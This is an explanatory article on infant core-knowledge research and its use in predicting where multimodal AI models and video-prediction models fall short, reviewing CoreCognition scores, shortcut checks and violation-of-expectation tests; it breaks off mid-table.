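# Core knowledge in infants as a guide to where AI capabilities lag

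## What core knowledge is and how it yields predictions about AI

Core knowledge is the hypothesis in developmental psychology that humans begin life with a few specialised systems for representing objects, number, places, shapes, agents (beings that act towards goals) and social partners, and that later learning builds on these systems. Its best-known advocate is the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who has studied infants since the 1970s. Some AI researchers infer that language models should fall furthest below people on the skills infants have before they can speak, because the models learn mainly from text and images and go through nothing like infancy. If that is right, developmental psychology can help predict where AI will lag. But such predictions are only as reliable as the infant evidence, which psychologists dispute more than readers of the AI literature might expect.

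### The systems and their marks

In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) proposed that the mind has four systems, which represent objects, agents and their actions, number, and the geometry of the surroundings. They added a fifth, for social partners, as a candidate. Spelke's book *What Babies Know* (2022) has chapters on six: objects, places, number, forms, agents and social cognition. Spelke and Kinzler placed their hypothesis between two older views, both of which they thought wrong. Locke and Hume, and later many neural-network researchers, saw the mind as a single learning device that handles everything, while evolutionary psychologists saw it as a large collection of special-purpose devices.

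Each system deals with general properties of things in its domain. For objects these are cohesion (an object moves as a connected whole), continuity (it travels on an unbroken path) and contact (it does not affect other objects at a distance). For agents they include having goals and pursuing them efficiently. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) places this knowledge between perception and belief, because it works automatically and without awareness, as seeing does, but like a belief it is about things nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an object one has not touched.

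A core system appears early in infancy, is shared with other animals, is limited in scope, and keeps working the same way in adults, whatever they come to believe. The limits are especially useful in research because they let investigators recognise the same system in different creatures. Infants can track about three objects at a time, and monkeys can track four. Human adults can track three or four separately moving objects, provided that the objects hold together and move continuously. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language reportedly has no number word beyond "two", show the same limit. A shared limit is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a shared success, because many different mechanisms could track a single object.

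Spelke also argues that the marks occur together. A system old enough to be common to humans and chicks had to be useful in very different habitats, so its content must be abstract, and anything so abstract stays useful at every age. This is a plausibility argument, and the later additions to the list rely on it. She finds the evidence clearest for objects, places and number. Her account of the social system has changed the most. In 2007 it was a system for telling "us" from "them", but by 2024 it concerned beings who engage with one another and share experiences. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, traced racial bias to perceptual experience and later beliefs instead.

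Core knowledge researchers set out to correct an older account by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into sensorimotor, preoperational, concrete operational and formal operational stages. Infants in the sensorimotor stage learn by sensing and acting. Children in the concrete operational stage understand, for instance, that spreading out a row of coins does not add coins, and from about twelve, in the formal operational stage, they can reason about abstract propositions. Piaget thought general learning processes drive the whole sequence, so an infant has to construct the idea of a lasting object from its own actions and lacks it until about nine months. Spelke instead attributes the idea to a specialised system that is present from the start and is not replaced at any later stage. IBE-UNESCO's *Cognitive development* gives the usual criticism of Piaget, that he underestimated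 what infants know about the physical world.

### The drawbridge experiment

Piaget found that babies younger than nine months who see a toy covered with a cloth do not lift the cloth, even though they can lift cloths and grasp toys. They may think the toy no longer exists, or they may be unable to organise the search. To tell these explanations apart, psychologists needed a test that required only looking.

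In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant watches a possible event and an impossible one, and researchers time how long it looks at each. If the infant looks longer at the impossible event, they take this as a sign that it expected something else. Psychologists often call this reaction "surprise". *Developments in young infants' reasoning about occluded objects* uses the word to mean only heightened attention after a failed expectation, with no claim about emotion.

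*Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) introduced the best-known test of this kind, and *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) extended it to younger babies. The main experiment in the 1987 paper included 24 infants aged from 4 months 2 days to 5 months 2 days. Each sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage, where a silver cardboard screen turned on a rod along its lower edge.

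In the first phase, called habituation, the infant watched the screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge that can fall flat on either side. This phase ended when the infant lost interest, which Baillargeon defined as a fall in looking time by half over three trials in a row, or after nine trials. Twelve of the infants then saw a yellow box with a clown's face standing behind the screen, and watched two events in alternation. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped at about 112 degrees, where it would have met the box. In the impossible event, the screen carried on through the full 180 degrees, and when it came back the box was in its place again. (An experimenter had lowered the box on a platform under the floor.) Observers who could not see the stage recorded the infant's looks.

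The infants tested with the box looked longer at the impossible full swing than at the possible short one, for 29.2 seconds on average against 17.7. A preference for novelty alone would have produced the opposite result, because habituation had made the full swing familiar and the short one was new. The other twelve infants saw the same two swings with no box and looked about equally, for 15.1 seconds at the full swing and 16.2 at the short one, so the full swing was not simply more interesting to watch. Baillargeon concluded that the infants understood both that the hidden box still existed and that the screen could not pass through it.

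The result is less consistent in younger infants. Forty babies aged three and a half to four months showed no reliable preference overall. Baillargeon then divided them by how quickly they had habituated. Among those who saw the box, nine fast habituators looked at the impossible event for 23.8 seconds and at the possible one for 14.7, while eleven slow habituators had no reliable preference. Dividing a group after seeing the data can easily produce false patterns, but she repeated the test with 24 new infants and a Mr Potato Head toy in place of the box, and got the same split. Even so, the groups were small and individual infants varied widely. The standard deviation around that average of 29.2 seconds was 20.6. Order also mattered, since across both groups of the main experiment only infants who saw the full swing first looked longer at it. Baillargeon regarded such effects as common in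 infant research and of little theoretical interest.

### Rich and lean readings

Baillargeon gives what psychologists call a rich interpretation, in which the infant represents a hidden object and works out how it should affect the screen. Lean interpretations explain the same looking times by simpler causes, mainly preferences for the new or the familiar. Infants usually prefer novelty, but an infant who has not finished taking in a display may still prefer what it already knows. In the drawbridge test, the impossible event has the same motion as the habituation event, so infants might look at it longer because it is familiar.

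Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, separated the effects of impossibility and familiarity. They habituated each of 36 infants to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a 120-degree swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through the block. Every infant then saw all three events, plus the 120-degree swing with no block. They concluded that novelty and familiarity determined how long the infants looked.

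Baillargeon's earlier data provide some evidence against the lean reading, which explains her result by familiarity. If that were right, the infants tested without a box should also have preferred the full swing, and they did not. The familiarity preference should also have been strongest in the slow habituators, who were still looking long at the end of habituation, yet only the fast habituators preferred the impossible event. A defender of the lean reading can reply that adding a box makes the scene harder to take in and so brings the familiarity preference back, which the drawbridge design does not rule out.

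Perceptual persistence is another lean explanation. The infant may keep a fading visual impression of the box and react when the screen moves through it. By Baillargeon's timings, the impression would have to last about two and a half seconds, from when the screen covered the box to when the two should have met. It would also have to be an impression of something solid, and the difference between such an impression and a representation of a hidden object is partly a matter of terminology.

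Spelke's defence is independent of the drawbridge experiment. When the psychologists Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler objected to inferring rich knowledge from simple looking behaviour, she answered that looking is a form of exploration, guided by what infants know, and that studies of reaching support all the findings about objects that she cites. Studies of locomotion in newly hatched chicks and other animals that move about from birth support many of them too. The evidence from reaching and locomotion is the stronger part of her case, because a preference for familiar displays cannot explain where an infant reaches in the dark. She also denies that the knowledge is rich. For example, when a toy duck and a shoe appear alternately from behind one screen, ten-month-olds show no sign of expecting two objects when the screen is removed.

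Even if the rich reading is correct, it leaves open where the knowledge came from. Nativists think early knowledge is largely built in, while empiricists think infants largely learn it through general mechanisms. Baillargeon left open whether infants are born with the notion of a lasting object or with a learning mechanism that arrives at it from a few observations, such as seeing their own hands pass in front of things. Spelke counts a system as innate if it works the first time the infant gets usable information about the things it applies to. That definition favours experiments on newborns and on animals reared in controlled conditions, and she relies heavily on studies of chicks that show such abilities without previous visual experience.

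Jeffrey Elman and colleagues developed the main alternative in their 1996 book *Rethinking Innateness*. They used neural networks to argue that genes fix the brain's broad architecture and the timing of its growth, while detailed knowledge, which would have to take the form of particular patterns of connection, mostly emerges as the brain learns. This matters for AI because, if they are right, a network with suitable input could learn what infants know without anyone building it in.

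### From infants to machines

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks that are easy for people can be extremely hard for machines, and vice versa. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. It gives no way to predict which easy tasks will be hard for machines. In 2017 the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues made a more definite proposal in *Building machines that learn and think like people*. They described the infant's early grasp of physics and psychology as "start-up software" that makes later learning fast, and argued that machines should have it too. Spelke and Blass (2017), in *Intelligent machines and human minds*, welcomed the project of building machines that think like people as central to understanding human intelligence.

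The step from advice to prediction came with multimodal models, which are language models that also take images or video as input. One can show such a model a version of an infant experiment and put a question to it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, stated the hypothesis that the failures of these models on simple tasks come from an absence of core knowledge. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child*, gave the fullest argument for it. With its premises spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

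1. People have core knowledge very early, and do not get it through language.
2. People's later and more complex skills rest on it.
3. Language models take in simple and advanced material together, mostly from text and images in which core knowledge goes unstated.
4. More training of the same kind does not supply what is missing.
5. Therefore models fall furthest short of people on the earliest skills, and go on falling short as they grow.

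Luo and colleagues also conclude that the missing foundation explains why models good at advanced tasks can fail when someone changes a small detail.

The argument requires only that core knowledge appear early and without language, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether it is innate. The claim that core knowledge goes unstated has some support from Spelke, who argued in her book that language never expresses it because it is unconscious and because everyone shares it, so there is no need to mention it. She has since softened this view because experiments by the psychologists Yi Lin and Moira Dillon suggest that ordinary descriptions of a drawing activate core knowledge. Text may also reflect core knowledge without stating it. A story in which someone goes back for the keys she left on the table makes sense only if keys stay where people put them, and a model that learns to predict millions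 of such stories might learn this too.

The weakest premise is the one about further training. Luo and colleagues quote the opposite view of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, whose 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* urged researchers to stop building in simple ways of thinking about space or objects, and to build general methods that can discover such things for themselves. Li and colleagues consider a related objection, that intelligence may be reachable by routes quite unlike human development. They reply that because other animals also have core knowledge, it may reflect principles of learning that recur in all intelligent agents, in which case scaling would produce it too. This is a reasonable defence of the importance of core knowledge, but it is hard to reconcile with their prediction, because it implies that the gap should eventually close by itself.

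Luo and colleagues offer three explanations of why models lack core knowledge, or seem to, and each leads to a different prediction. If people have built-in faculties that any general learner needs, the lag should persist whatever the training data. Luo and colleagues doubt this explanation. If the knowledge is in the network but "buried too deeply" to use, in the philosopher David Chalmers's phrase, then better ways of drawing it out should help without any new learning. If the problem is the order and content of what models learn, training on the sort of experience a child has should fix it. They favour this last remedy and propose generating large numbers of simulated developmental experiments as training data. A model trained this way would need to be tested on tasks rather different from those experiments, because success on similar ones would be little evidence of core knowledge.

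### What would count for and against the prediction

Researchers usually test such claims with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score many models in the same way. A raw score means little without a human baseline, which is the score that a stated number of people of a stated age reach on the same items, and the chance level, which is the score that guessing would give. Guessing yields 50 per cent when there are two answers to choose from and 25 per cent when there are four. A model that scores 60 per cent has therefore covered only a fifth of the distance from guessing to a perfect score in the two-answer case, but nearly half of it in the four-answer case. A comparison between early and late skills that ignores this can show a lag that is due only to the number of options.

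A model may also score well by using a shortcut, a feature of the test items that gives the right answer without the skill being tested. Suppose a test of memory for hidden objects uses videos of a ball hidden under one of three cups, and the ball usually ends up under the middle one. A model that always picks the middle cup will seem to track hidden objects. Explaining its score by the shortcut is the lean reading of its success. A remedy similar to that of Bogartz and colleagues is to vary the items so that the skill and the shortcut lead to different answers.

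The opposite mistake is to take a failure as proof that the skill is missing. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do in principle, from performance, what they manage on a given occasion. Piaget's babies did not lift the cloth, and he inferred that they had no notion of a lasting object. Baillargeon suggested that they had the notion but could not yet act on one object to get at another. She admitted that this explanation was incomplete, since babies of three or four months will pull a chain to shake a toy at its other end. A multimodal model can likewise fail because it misreads the image or the question, or because it does not use an ability that it would use if the question were asked differently.

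With those precautions, the prediction succeeds if models fall furthest short of people on the skills that appear earliest in infants, and if that shortfall persists as models grow. It fails if the size of the shortfall is unrelated to the age at which a skill emerges, or if the gaps close with ordinary training, meaning training not designed around core knowledge. It is quite possible that one generation of models will have the predicted lag and a later one will not. In that case, core knowledge would have correctly described AI for a period, but the claim that scaling cannot help would be false.

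Most tests of early skills depend on pictures or video, whereas a model may be able to answer questions about tools or intentions partly from general knowledge expressed in words. Weak image processing could therefore produce the predicted pattern even if the age at which children develop a skill were irrelevant. A fair test would vary the form of the input independently of that age.

The prediction also depends on which skills count as early, and Spelke and Piaget disagree about this. According to Spelke's evidence, three-month-old infants already treat actions as directed at goals. Li and colleagues use the term "core knowledge" but arrange their twelve abilities by Piaget's stages, with understanding intentions in the last stage. If a model does well on intentions, that supports the prediction under Piaget's ordering but counts against it under Spelke's, unless the test items demand much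 more than infants can do.

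## The broadest test: 230 models on twelve early abilities

CoreCognition is the broadest test so far of whether AI models lack the skills of early childhood. Li and colleagues built it to check their hypothesis about core knowledge and presented the results at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They tested 230 multimodal models, 205 open-source and 25 proprietary, on its 1,503 questions about images and videos, and concluded that models struggle most with the abilities children develop first. Models of that period did score poorly on several early skills, but their scores fit the order of child development less well.

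### Questions and scoring

The test covers twelve abilities, which Li and colleagues assigned to three of Piaget's stages:

- The sensorimotor abilities are boundary (seeing where one object ends and another begins), continuity (knowing that a train with its two ends sticking out of a tunnel is one train), permanence (knowing that hidden objects still exist), spatiality (grasping where things are in relation to each other) and perceptual constancy (knowing that a ball does not shrink as it flies away).
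- The concrete operational abilities are intuitive physics, perspective-taking (working out what someone else sees), conservation (knowing that water poured into a wider glass is still the same amount) and hierarchical relations (knowing that all roses are flowers but not all flowers are roses).
- The formal operational abilities are understanding intentions, mechanical reasoning and tool use.

They left out the preoperational stage, which they regard as a transition. Number has no category of its own and is tested mainly through conservation, although Spelke considers it one of the best-supported core systems.

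For each ability, the researchers wrote five to ten scenarios based on developmental experiments, and twelve annotators turned these into questions. In one scenario for permanence, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles them, and the model has to say where the ball is. To answer correctly, the model must know that the ball still exists and also keep track of the cup it is under.

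Li and colleagues made the questions harder than infant tests because the models have the knowledge of educated adults. They also checked the questions on 20 adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They report human averages of only 76 per cent on spatiality and 79 per cent on continuity. A model could therefore fail many of these questions and still know everything about objects and places that an infant knows.

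Some models favour whichever option comes first. To cancel this out, the researchers asked each four-option question four times, moving the options round each time, and scored the share of correct answers. A guesser would be expected to score 25 per cent this way, compared with 0.4 per cent if all four answers had to be right. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if they could not match it to any option, and excluded 12 models that gave such answers at least a fifth of the time.

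### The gap at each stage

The models were more accurate on the formal operational abilities than on either of the earlier groups, and the difference was far too large to be chance. To compare abilities with different numbers of options, Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by its chance level, which is a poor correction because it gives abilities different maximum scores. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the test again on newer models in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, and put the chance level at 22 per cent for tool use and 50 per cent for perceptual constancy. A perfect score is therefore about 4.5 on tool use and only 2 on perceptual constancy. Even the human scores would seem to improve with stage, from an average of 2.4 on the sensorimotor abilities to 3.2 on the formal operational ones, though people's actual accuracy hardly differs (84 and 87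 per cent). Models' uncorrected accuracies also rise, so the division exaggerates the pattern but does not create it.

Subtracting the human score from the model's on each ability is more informative. The table shows this gap for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, using scores from Li and colleagues, and for GPT-5, which Cai and colleagues tested in 2025. Scores are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

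| Ability | Stage | Chance | People | GPT-4o | Gap | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sensorimotor | 38.9 | 85.7 | 87.2 | +1.5 | 84.3 | −1.4 |
| Continuity | Sensorimotor | 26.5 | 78.9 | 63.4 | −15.5 | 69.4 | −9.5 |
| Permanence | Sensorimotor | 40.0 | 88.1 | 52.9 | −35.2 | 70.0 | −18.1 |
| Spatiality | Sensorimotor | 29.4 | 75.6 | 68.0 | −7.6 | 69.9 | −5.6 |
| Perceptual constancy | Sensorimotor | 49.7 | 90.7 | 81.2 | −9.5 | 92.7 | +2.0 |
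| Intuitive physics | Concrete operational | 48.3 | 91.5 | 58.8 | −32.7 | 75.8 | −15.7 |
| Perspective-taking | Concrete operational | 40.1 | 92.0 | 43.1 | −48.9 | 80.0 | −12.0 |
| Conservation | Concrete operational | 48.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | −18.9 | 96.3 | +7.4 |
| Hierarchical relations | Concrete operational | 30.3 | 71.9 | 57.5 | −14.4 | 83.8 | +11.9 |
| Intentions | Formal operational | 26.7 | 82.0 | 85.2 | +3.2 | 85.2 | +3.2 |
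| Mechanical reasoning | Formal operational | 36.5 | 87.7 | 77.5 | −10.2 | 83.4 | −4.3 |
| Tool use | Formal operational | 22.4 | 91.9 | 96.9 | +5.0 | 99.6 | +7.8 |

On average, GPT-4o scored 13.3 points below people on the sensorimotor abilities, 28.7 below on the concrete operational ones and 0.7 below on the formal operational ones, so it fell furthest behind in the middle stage. Its worst ability was perspective-taking, which the researchers say children develop between the ages of three and six, and it scored slightly above people on boundary, one of the earliest abilities. Chance levels do not explain this pattern, because it remains when scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100. The average gaps then become 21, 51 and 2 points, in the same order. GPT-4o's results contradict the strict prediction that the shortfall is largest where children start earliest,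 but they fit a looser one, that the model lags more on the first two stages than on the last.

Even the looser prediction depends on how one sorts the abilities. Li and colleagues put intentions last because children fully understand them only at about twelve, yet their own example, seeing that someone who reaches for a cup wants to drink, is close to what infants can do. If intentions move to the earliest group, GPT-4o's average gap in that group falls to 10.5 points, and its gap in the latest group grows to 2.6. The researchers also leave hierarchical relations out when they describe the lower-level abilities on which models trail people, and suggest that models may treat these relations as advanced reasoning.

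Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 21.6 points below people overall, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 15.9 points below. These gaps imply a human average of 90.8 per cent, but their table gives 87.0, which would make the gaps 17.7 and 12.1.

A more serious problem is that seven of the 30 rows in their table show the reverse pattern, with good scores on perspective-taking and poor ones on intentions. The open-source model QVQ-72B-Preview gets 83 per cent on perspective-taking and 31 per cent on intentions, which is close to guessing. If those rows were right, the deficit would be far from universal. They are probably wrong, possibly because the two columns were swapped. For the open-source model InternVL3-78B, the table gives about 71 per cent on perspective-taking and 34 per cent on intentions, but Cai and colleagues measured 32 and 83 per cent. Most of the seven rows are for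 reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and Li and colleagues themselves report that such models do worse on perspective-taking than their ordinary counterparts.

### Do later abilities rest on earlier ones?

In people, early abilities are supposed to support later ones. Li and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models by measuring how strongly scores on different abilities correlate across models. Several of the later abilities correlated with one another, at above 0.65 in some clusters, but many other correlations were below 0.4. Permanence, spatiality, continuity, perspective-taking, conservation and intuitive physics correlated only weakly with most later abilities. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues contrasted this with people, whose abilities they say correlate highly within and across stages. They concluded that models acquire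 advanced skills without the foundations.

Noisy scores could produce the same result. The observed correlation between two tests is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation is about 0.38. Most models in the published table score between 30 and 60 per cent on permanence, where guessing gives 40, so luck may account for much of the difference between models. If so, a weak correlation with tool use is hard to interpret.

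The weak links are also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's findings. Li and colleagues compared scores on the twelve abilities with the same models' results on 26 public benchmarks and on nine higher-level abilities from SEED-Bench, a general test of multimodal models. Except for perspective-taking and intuitive physics, the abilities strongly predicted nearly all these results. The main exception was the chart-reading benchmark ChartQA. They see this as support for the view that core knowledge is essential to higher-level reasoning. But if permanence is only weakly related to the later abilities in their own test, it is unclear why it should underpin success on other benchmarks.

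A likely explanation is that stronger models do better at almost everything. That alone would make most abilities predict most benchmarks, even if no ability depended on another. To find out whether later skills need earlier ones, researchers would have to train a model's early skills and see whether the later ones improve too. Li and colleagues list this kind of causal test as future work.

### Size, reasoning and prompts

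The claim that scaling does not help rests on a regression. For each ability, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against model size, using 219 models and all 11 prompts, and treated the slope as a measure of how much size helps. On seven of the nine abilities in the first two stages, all but hierarchical relations and perceptual constancy, accuracy rose significantly less with size than on the formal operational abilities. Larger models did worse on perspective-taking.

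A systematic error may explain that decline. Most ordinary models in the table score between 25 and 40 per cent on perspective-taking, below the chance level of 40. A model that lacked the skill would score about at chance, so these models must favour a particular wrong answer. Li and colleagues suspect an egocentric bias, in which the model reports what is visible from the camera instead of from the other person's position. If so, a larger model that reads the picture more accurately would give the wrong answer more consistently.

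Size is also a crude measure of scaling when models differ in their training data and their date. Within single families, Cai and colleagues found that larger models sometimes did better on perspective-taking and sometimes did not. The open-source Qwen2.5-VL scored 31 per cent with 3 billion parameters and 28 per cent with 72 billion, while OpenAI's GPT-5 family rose from 47 per cent for the nano version to 61 for the mini and 80 for the full model. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), training on a large set of spatial examples lifted models above GPT-5 on perspective-taking tests. Because that training was targeted, the result does not show that the gap closes by itself.

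Reasoning models did little better than ordinary ones. Li and colleagues compared several open-source reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025 with versions of the same models that answer directly, and found no significant difference on ten of the twelve abilities. The reasoning models did somewhat better on perceptual constancy, though the difference missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.067), and worse on perspective-taking (p = 0.004). OpenAI's o1, which was not in this comparison, had the highest average in the table at 74.9 per cent, and beat GPT-4o by 17 points on intuitive physics and 12 on perspective-taking.

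The prompts included asking the model to think step by step, offering it a 200-dollar tip and threatening it with a penalty. Most made no difference. Only a short description of the concept under test helped, raising accuracy by just over 6 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the description works as a retrieval cue for knowledge spread thinly across the network. The result fits that explanation, but a gain of 6 points leaves most of GPT-4o's gap unexplained. The description could also act as a hint. Their short definition of conservation mentions "invariances of properties despite transformations", and a model given that phrase just before a question about poured water hardly needs visual information about the glasses to answer.

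### Concept Hacking

Li and colleagues designed a check, which they call Concept Hacking, because models might reach right answers by shortcuts. They made a second version of 45 questions, keeping the wording but altering the image to reverse the correct answer. One original image shows a bridge of even width running out to sea. The bridge appears to narrow with distance, but a viewer with perceptual constancy knows that it does not. In the altered image, the bridge really does narrow, while the viewing angle and surroundings stay the same.

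There are four possible outcomes for each pair:

| Original image | Altered image | How the researchers interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Core knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | Shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | Core deficit |
| Wrong | Wrong | Core deficit |

A model that gets only the original image wrong is right about the altered one by accident. It may treat things that look thinner towards the horizon as actually thinner, which happens to be true of the altered bridge.

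Most models scored above chance on both versions but well below people. One cluster did well on the altered images and worse than chance on the originals. A second cluster, smaller according to Li and colleagues' project page, showed the reverse pattern and so seemed to rely on shortcuts. When asked about the bridge that really narrows, GPT-4o, which was in this second cluster, said that "the converging lines of the bridge create an illusion of decreasing width". It had evidently learned the standard explanation of the illusion and gave it without checking the picture.

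Forty-five pairs are enough to reveal this kind of mistake, but too few to classify individual models with confidence. On 45 two-option questions, a model that guesses will score more than seven points from 50 per cent about a third of the time. There are also fewer than four pairs per ability. Li and colleagues claim more than the data support when they say that deficits and shortcuts intensify as models grow, because they also report that susceptibility to Concept Hacking has no straightforward relation to size.

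Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) later applied the same idea to conservation on a much larger scale in their benchmark paper, *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*. They made 192 videos in which a number, length, size or volume stays the same while its appearance changes, and paired each with a video in which the quantity changes. They tested 112 models, giving them between 3 and 16 frames from each video. The models' overall accuracy ranged from about 20 to 69 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among the three options and an average of 98 per cent for six people.

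Most models got 40 to 80 per cent of the conserving videos right but only 10 to 40 per cent of those in which the quantity changed, and models that did better on one kind tended to do worse on the other (r = −0.51). They seem to answer "the same" by default. When Luo and colleagues required both answers in a pair to be right, 82 of the 112 models scored under 10 per cent, below the 11 per cent expected from guessing. Extra frames and different prompts did not help. A high score on ordinary conservation questions, such as GPT-5's 96 per cent on CoreCognition, is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the model can also tell when a quantity has changed.

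### What changed with GPT-5

Li and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the test by Cai and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 84.4 per cent and people averaged 87.0, a gap of less than 3 points, compared with nearly 18 for GPT-4o. Perspective-taking improved most, from 43 to 80 per cent. This is strong evidence against the view that AI would progress without improving at the early skills, although OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-5, and the training may have included material aimed at such skills.

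GPT-5's remaining gaps fit the developmental order better than GPT-4o's did. On average, it was 6.5 points behind people on the sensorimotor abilities, 2.1 behind on the concrete operational ones, and 2.2 ahead on the formal operational ones. But much of the sensorimotor gap comes from permanence, which seems to have been tested with few questions. Nearly all the permanence scores that Cai and colleagues report are multiples of 2.5, which suggests only about 40 scored answers, and each question counts several times with its options rotated. Without permanence, the sensorimotor gap is 3.6 points, and a difference of a point or two between stages is too small to support a theory of how minds develop.

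Near-human performance on CoreCognition is also weak evidence of general spatial skill. Cai and colleagues ran seven other spatial benchmarks, and the best model scored more than 40 points below people on six of them after correction for guessing. Adults do unusually poorly on CoreCognition, so their level is easier for models to reach.

Researchers still cite the original result as a general fact about multimodal models. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) gives it as one reason why such models cannot be trusted to judge whether a video obeys basic physics. The result may hold for current models, but scores from 2024 and early 2025 cannot establish that. Newer models have been easier to test since February 2026, when two standard evaluation toolkits, lmms-eval and VLMEvalKit, added the benchmark. However, later models may have trained on the questions and answers, which have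 been public since July 2025. A high score would be more convincing if the model also did well on new Concept Hacking pairs. The public *CoreCognition* dataset has only 80 Concept Hacking questions among its 1,503, and later models may have trained on those too.

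## Hidden objects and impossible events in video models

On CoreCognition, GPT-5 fell furthest behind people on object permanence, though that result rests on few questions. Researchers can test this knowledge more directly by giving machines the violation-of-expectation test that psychologists give infants. If a model that predicts video understands object permanence, it should make larger errors on an impossible event than on a possible one. By 2025 some video models scored almost perfectly on simple scenes, but a flaw in the clips may explain much of that success. The same kind of model does little better than guessing on realistic scenes. Multimodal language models were also close to guessing in 2025, but have since improved a lot.

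### What infants expect of objects

Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke tested cohesion in 1983 with a rod and a box. Four-month-olds watched a rod slide from side to side behind a box that hid its middle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers took the box away and alternately showed them a complete rod and two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, as if they had expected one rod, even though the pieces matched what they had seen. Infants who had watched a stationary rod had no preference, so infants seem to rely on the ends moving together. In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues found that newborns instead looked longer at the complete rod, which suggests that the ability develops during the first months, through learning or maturation.

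In 1992, Spelke and three colleagues tested infants' understanding of continuity and solidity. Four-month-olds saw a ball drop behind a screen, which then rose to show the ball on the floor. The researchers then put a shelf above the floor and dropped the ball again. The infants looked longer when the ball turned up on the floor, below the shelf, than when it lay on the shelf, even though they had seen it on the floor before. In a version with a rolling ball, infants of two and a half months reacted the same way. But four-month-olds did not look longer when a falling ball came to rest in mid-air.

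Expectations about support take longer to develop. In another 1992 study, Baillargeon and two colleagues had a gloved hand push a box towards the edge of a platform. Infants of six and a half months looked longer when the box stayed up with only 15 per cent of its base on the platform than when 70 per cent was on it, while infants about a month younger did not. If machines followed the same order, they would master solidity before support.

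### Surprise as prediction error

A video-prediction model uses the first frames of a clip to predict what follows. Researchers compare the prediction with the real continuation and call the size of the error "surprise". Some models predict pixels, while others predict representations, which are lists of numbers that a network uses to encode its input. For models that predict representations, surprise is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual numbers.

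Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen then falls. In the possible clip the ball is there, and in the impossible clip it has vanished. The numbers below are invented.

| Part of the clip | Surprise, possible clip | Surprise, impossible clip |
|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls towards the screen | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ball is behind the screen | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Screen falls | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Scene afterwards | 0.40 | 0.44 |
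| Average | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The model gets this pair right because the impossible clip has the higher average. The model's score is the percentage of pairs it gets right, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Neither the size nor the cause of the difference between the two averages affects the score. Judging single clips is harder, because a possible clip with a busy background might average 0.50, which is higher than the impossible clip's average here.

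The benchmark IntPhys, which Ronan Riochet and colleagues introduced in 2018, reduces the risk of shortcuts by using sets of four clips, two possible and two impossible. In its permanence test, one possible clip might show one object throughout, while the other shows two. Each impossible clip joins the beginning of one possible clip to the end of the other, so that an object appears or disappears behind a screen. A model that makes larger errors whenever there are two objects at the end will be right about one impossible clip and wrong about the other.

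### From PLATO to V-JEPA

IntPhys tests permanence, continuity and shape constancy (objects do not change shape) in plain computer-generated scenes. It attracted little work at first, and *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) lists only two published solutions.

In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind presented PLATO, a model based on ideas from developmental psychology. It receives each frame with masks showing which pixels belong to which object, encodes every object separately, and predicts each one's next state from its past and from the other objects. After training on computer-generated scenes, PLATO made larger prediction errors on impossible events than on possible ones for all five principles tested: continuity, solidity, persistence, unchangeableness and directional inertia. Just 28 hours of video was enough training to produce this effect. Similar models without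 separate object codes did much worse. This is good evidence that dividing a scene into objects helps, but the masks did that for PLATO, whereas Kellman and Spelke's infants had to do it themselves.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used a model without object codes, Meta's V-JEPA, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA learns from ordinary videos with parts of the picture masked out. One network encodes the visible parts, a second predicts the representation of the missing parts, and a slowly updated copy of the first produces the target for that prediction. Because V-JEPA does not have to reproduce pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details such as fluttering leaves.

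The largest V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys and 66 per cent on GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses film of real objects. The pixel predictor VideoMAEv2 and the multimodal models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did little better than untrained networks. The multimodal models' scores are not directly comparable with the others, because these models had to identify in words which of two videos was impossible. Gemini gave no usable choice in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, and the researchers counted these as errors.

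Garrido and colleagues also trained a smaller V-JEPA five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks. These are the principles on which training made a significant difference, with average accuracy in per cent:

| Test | Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
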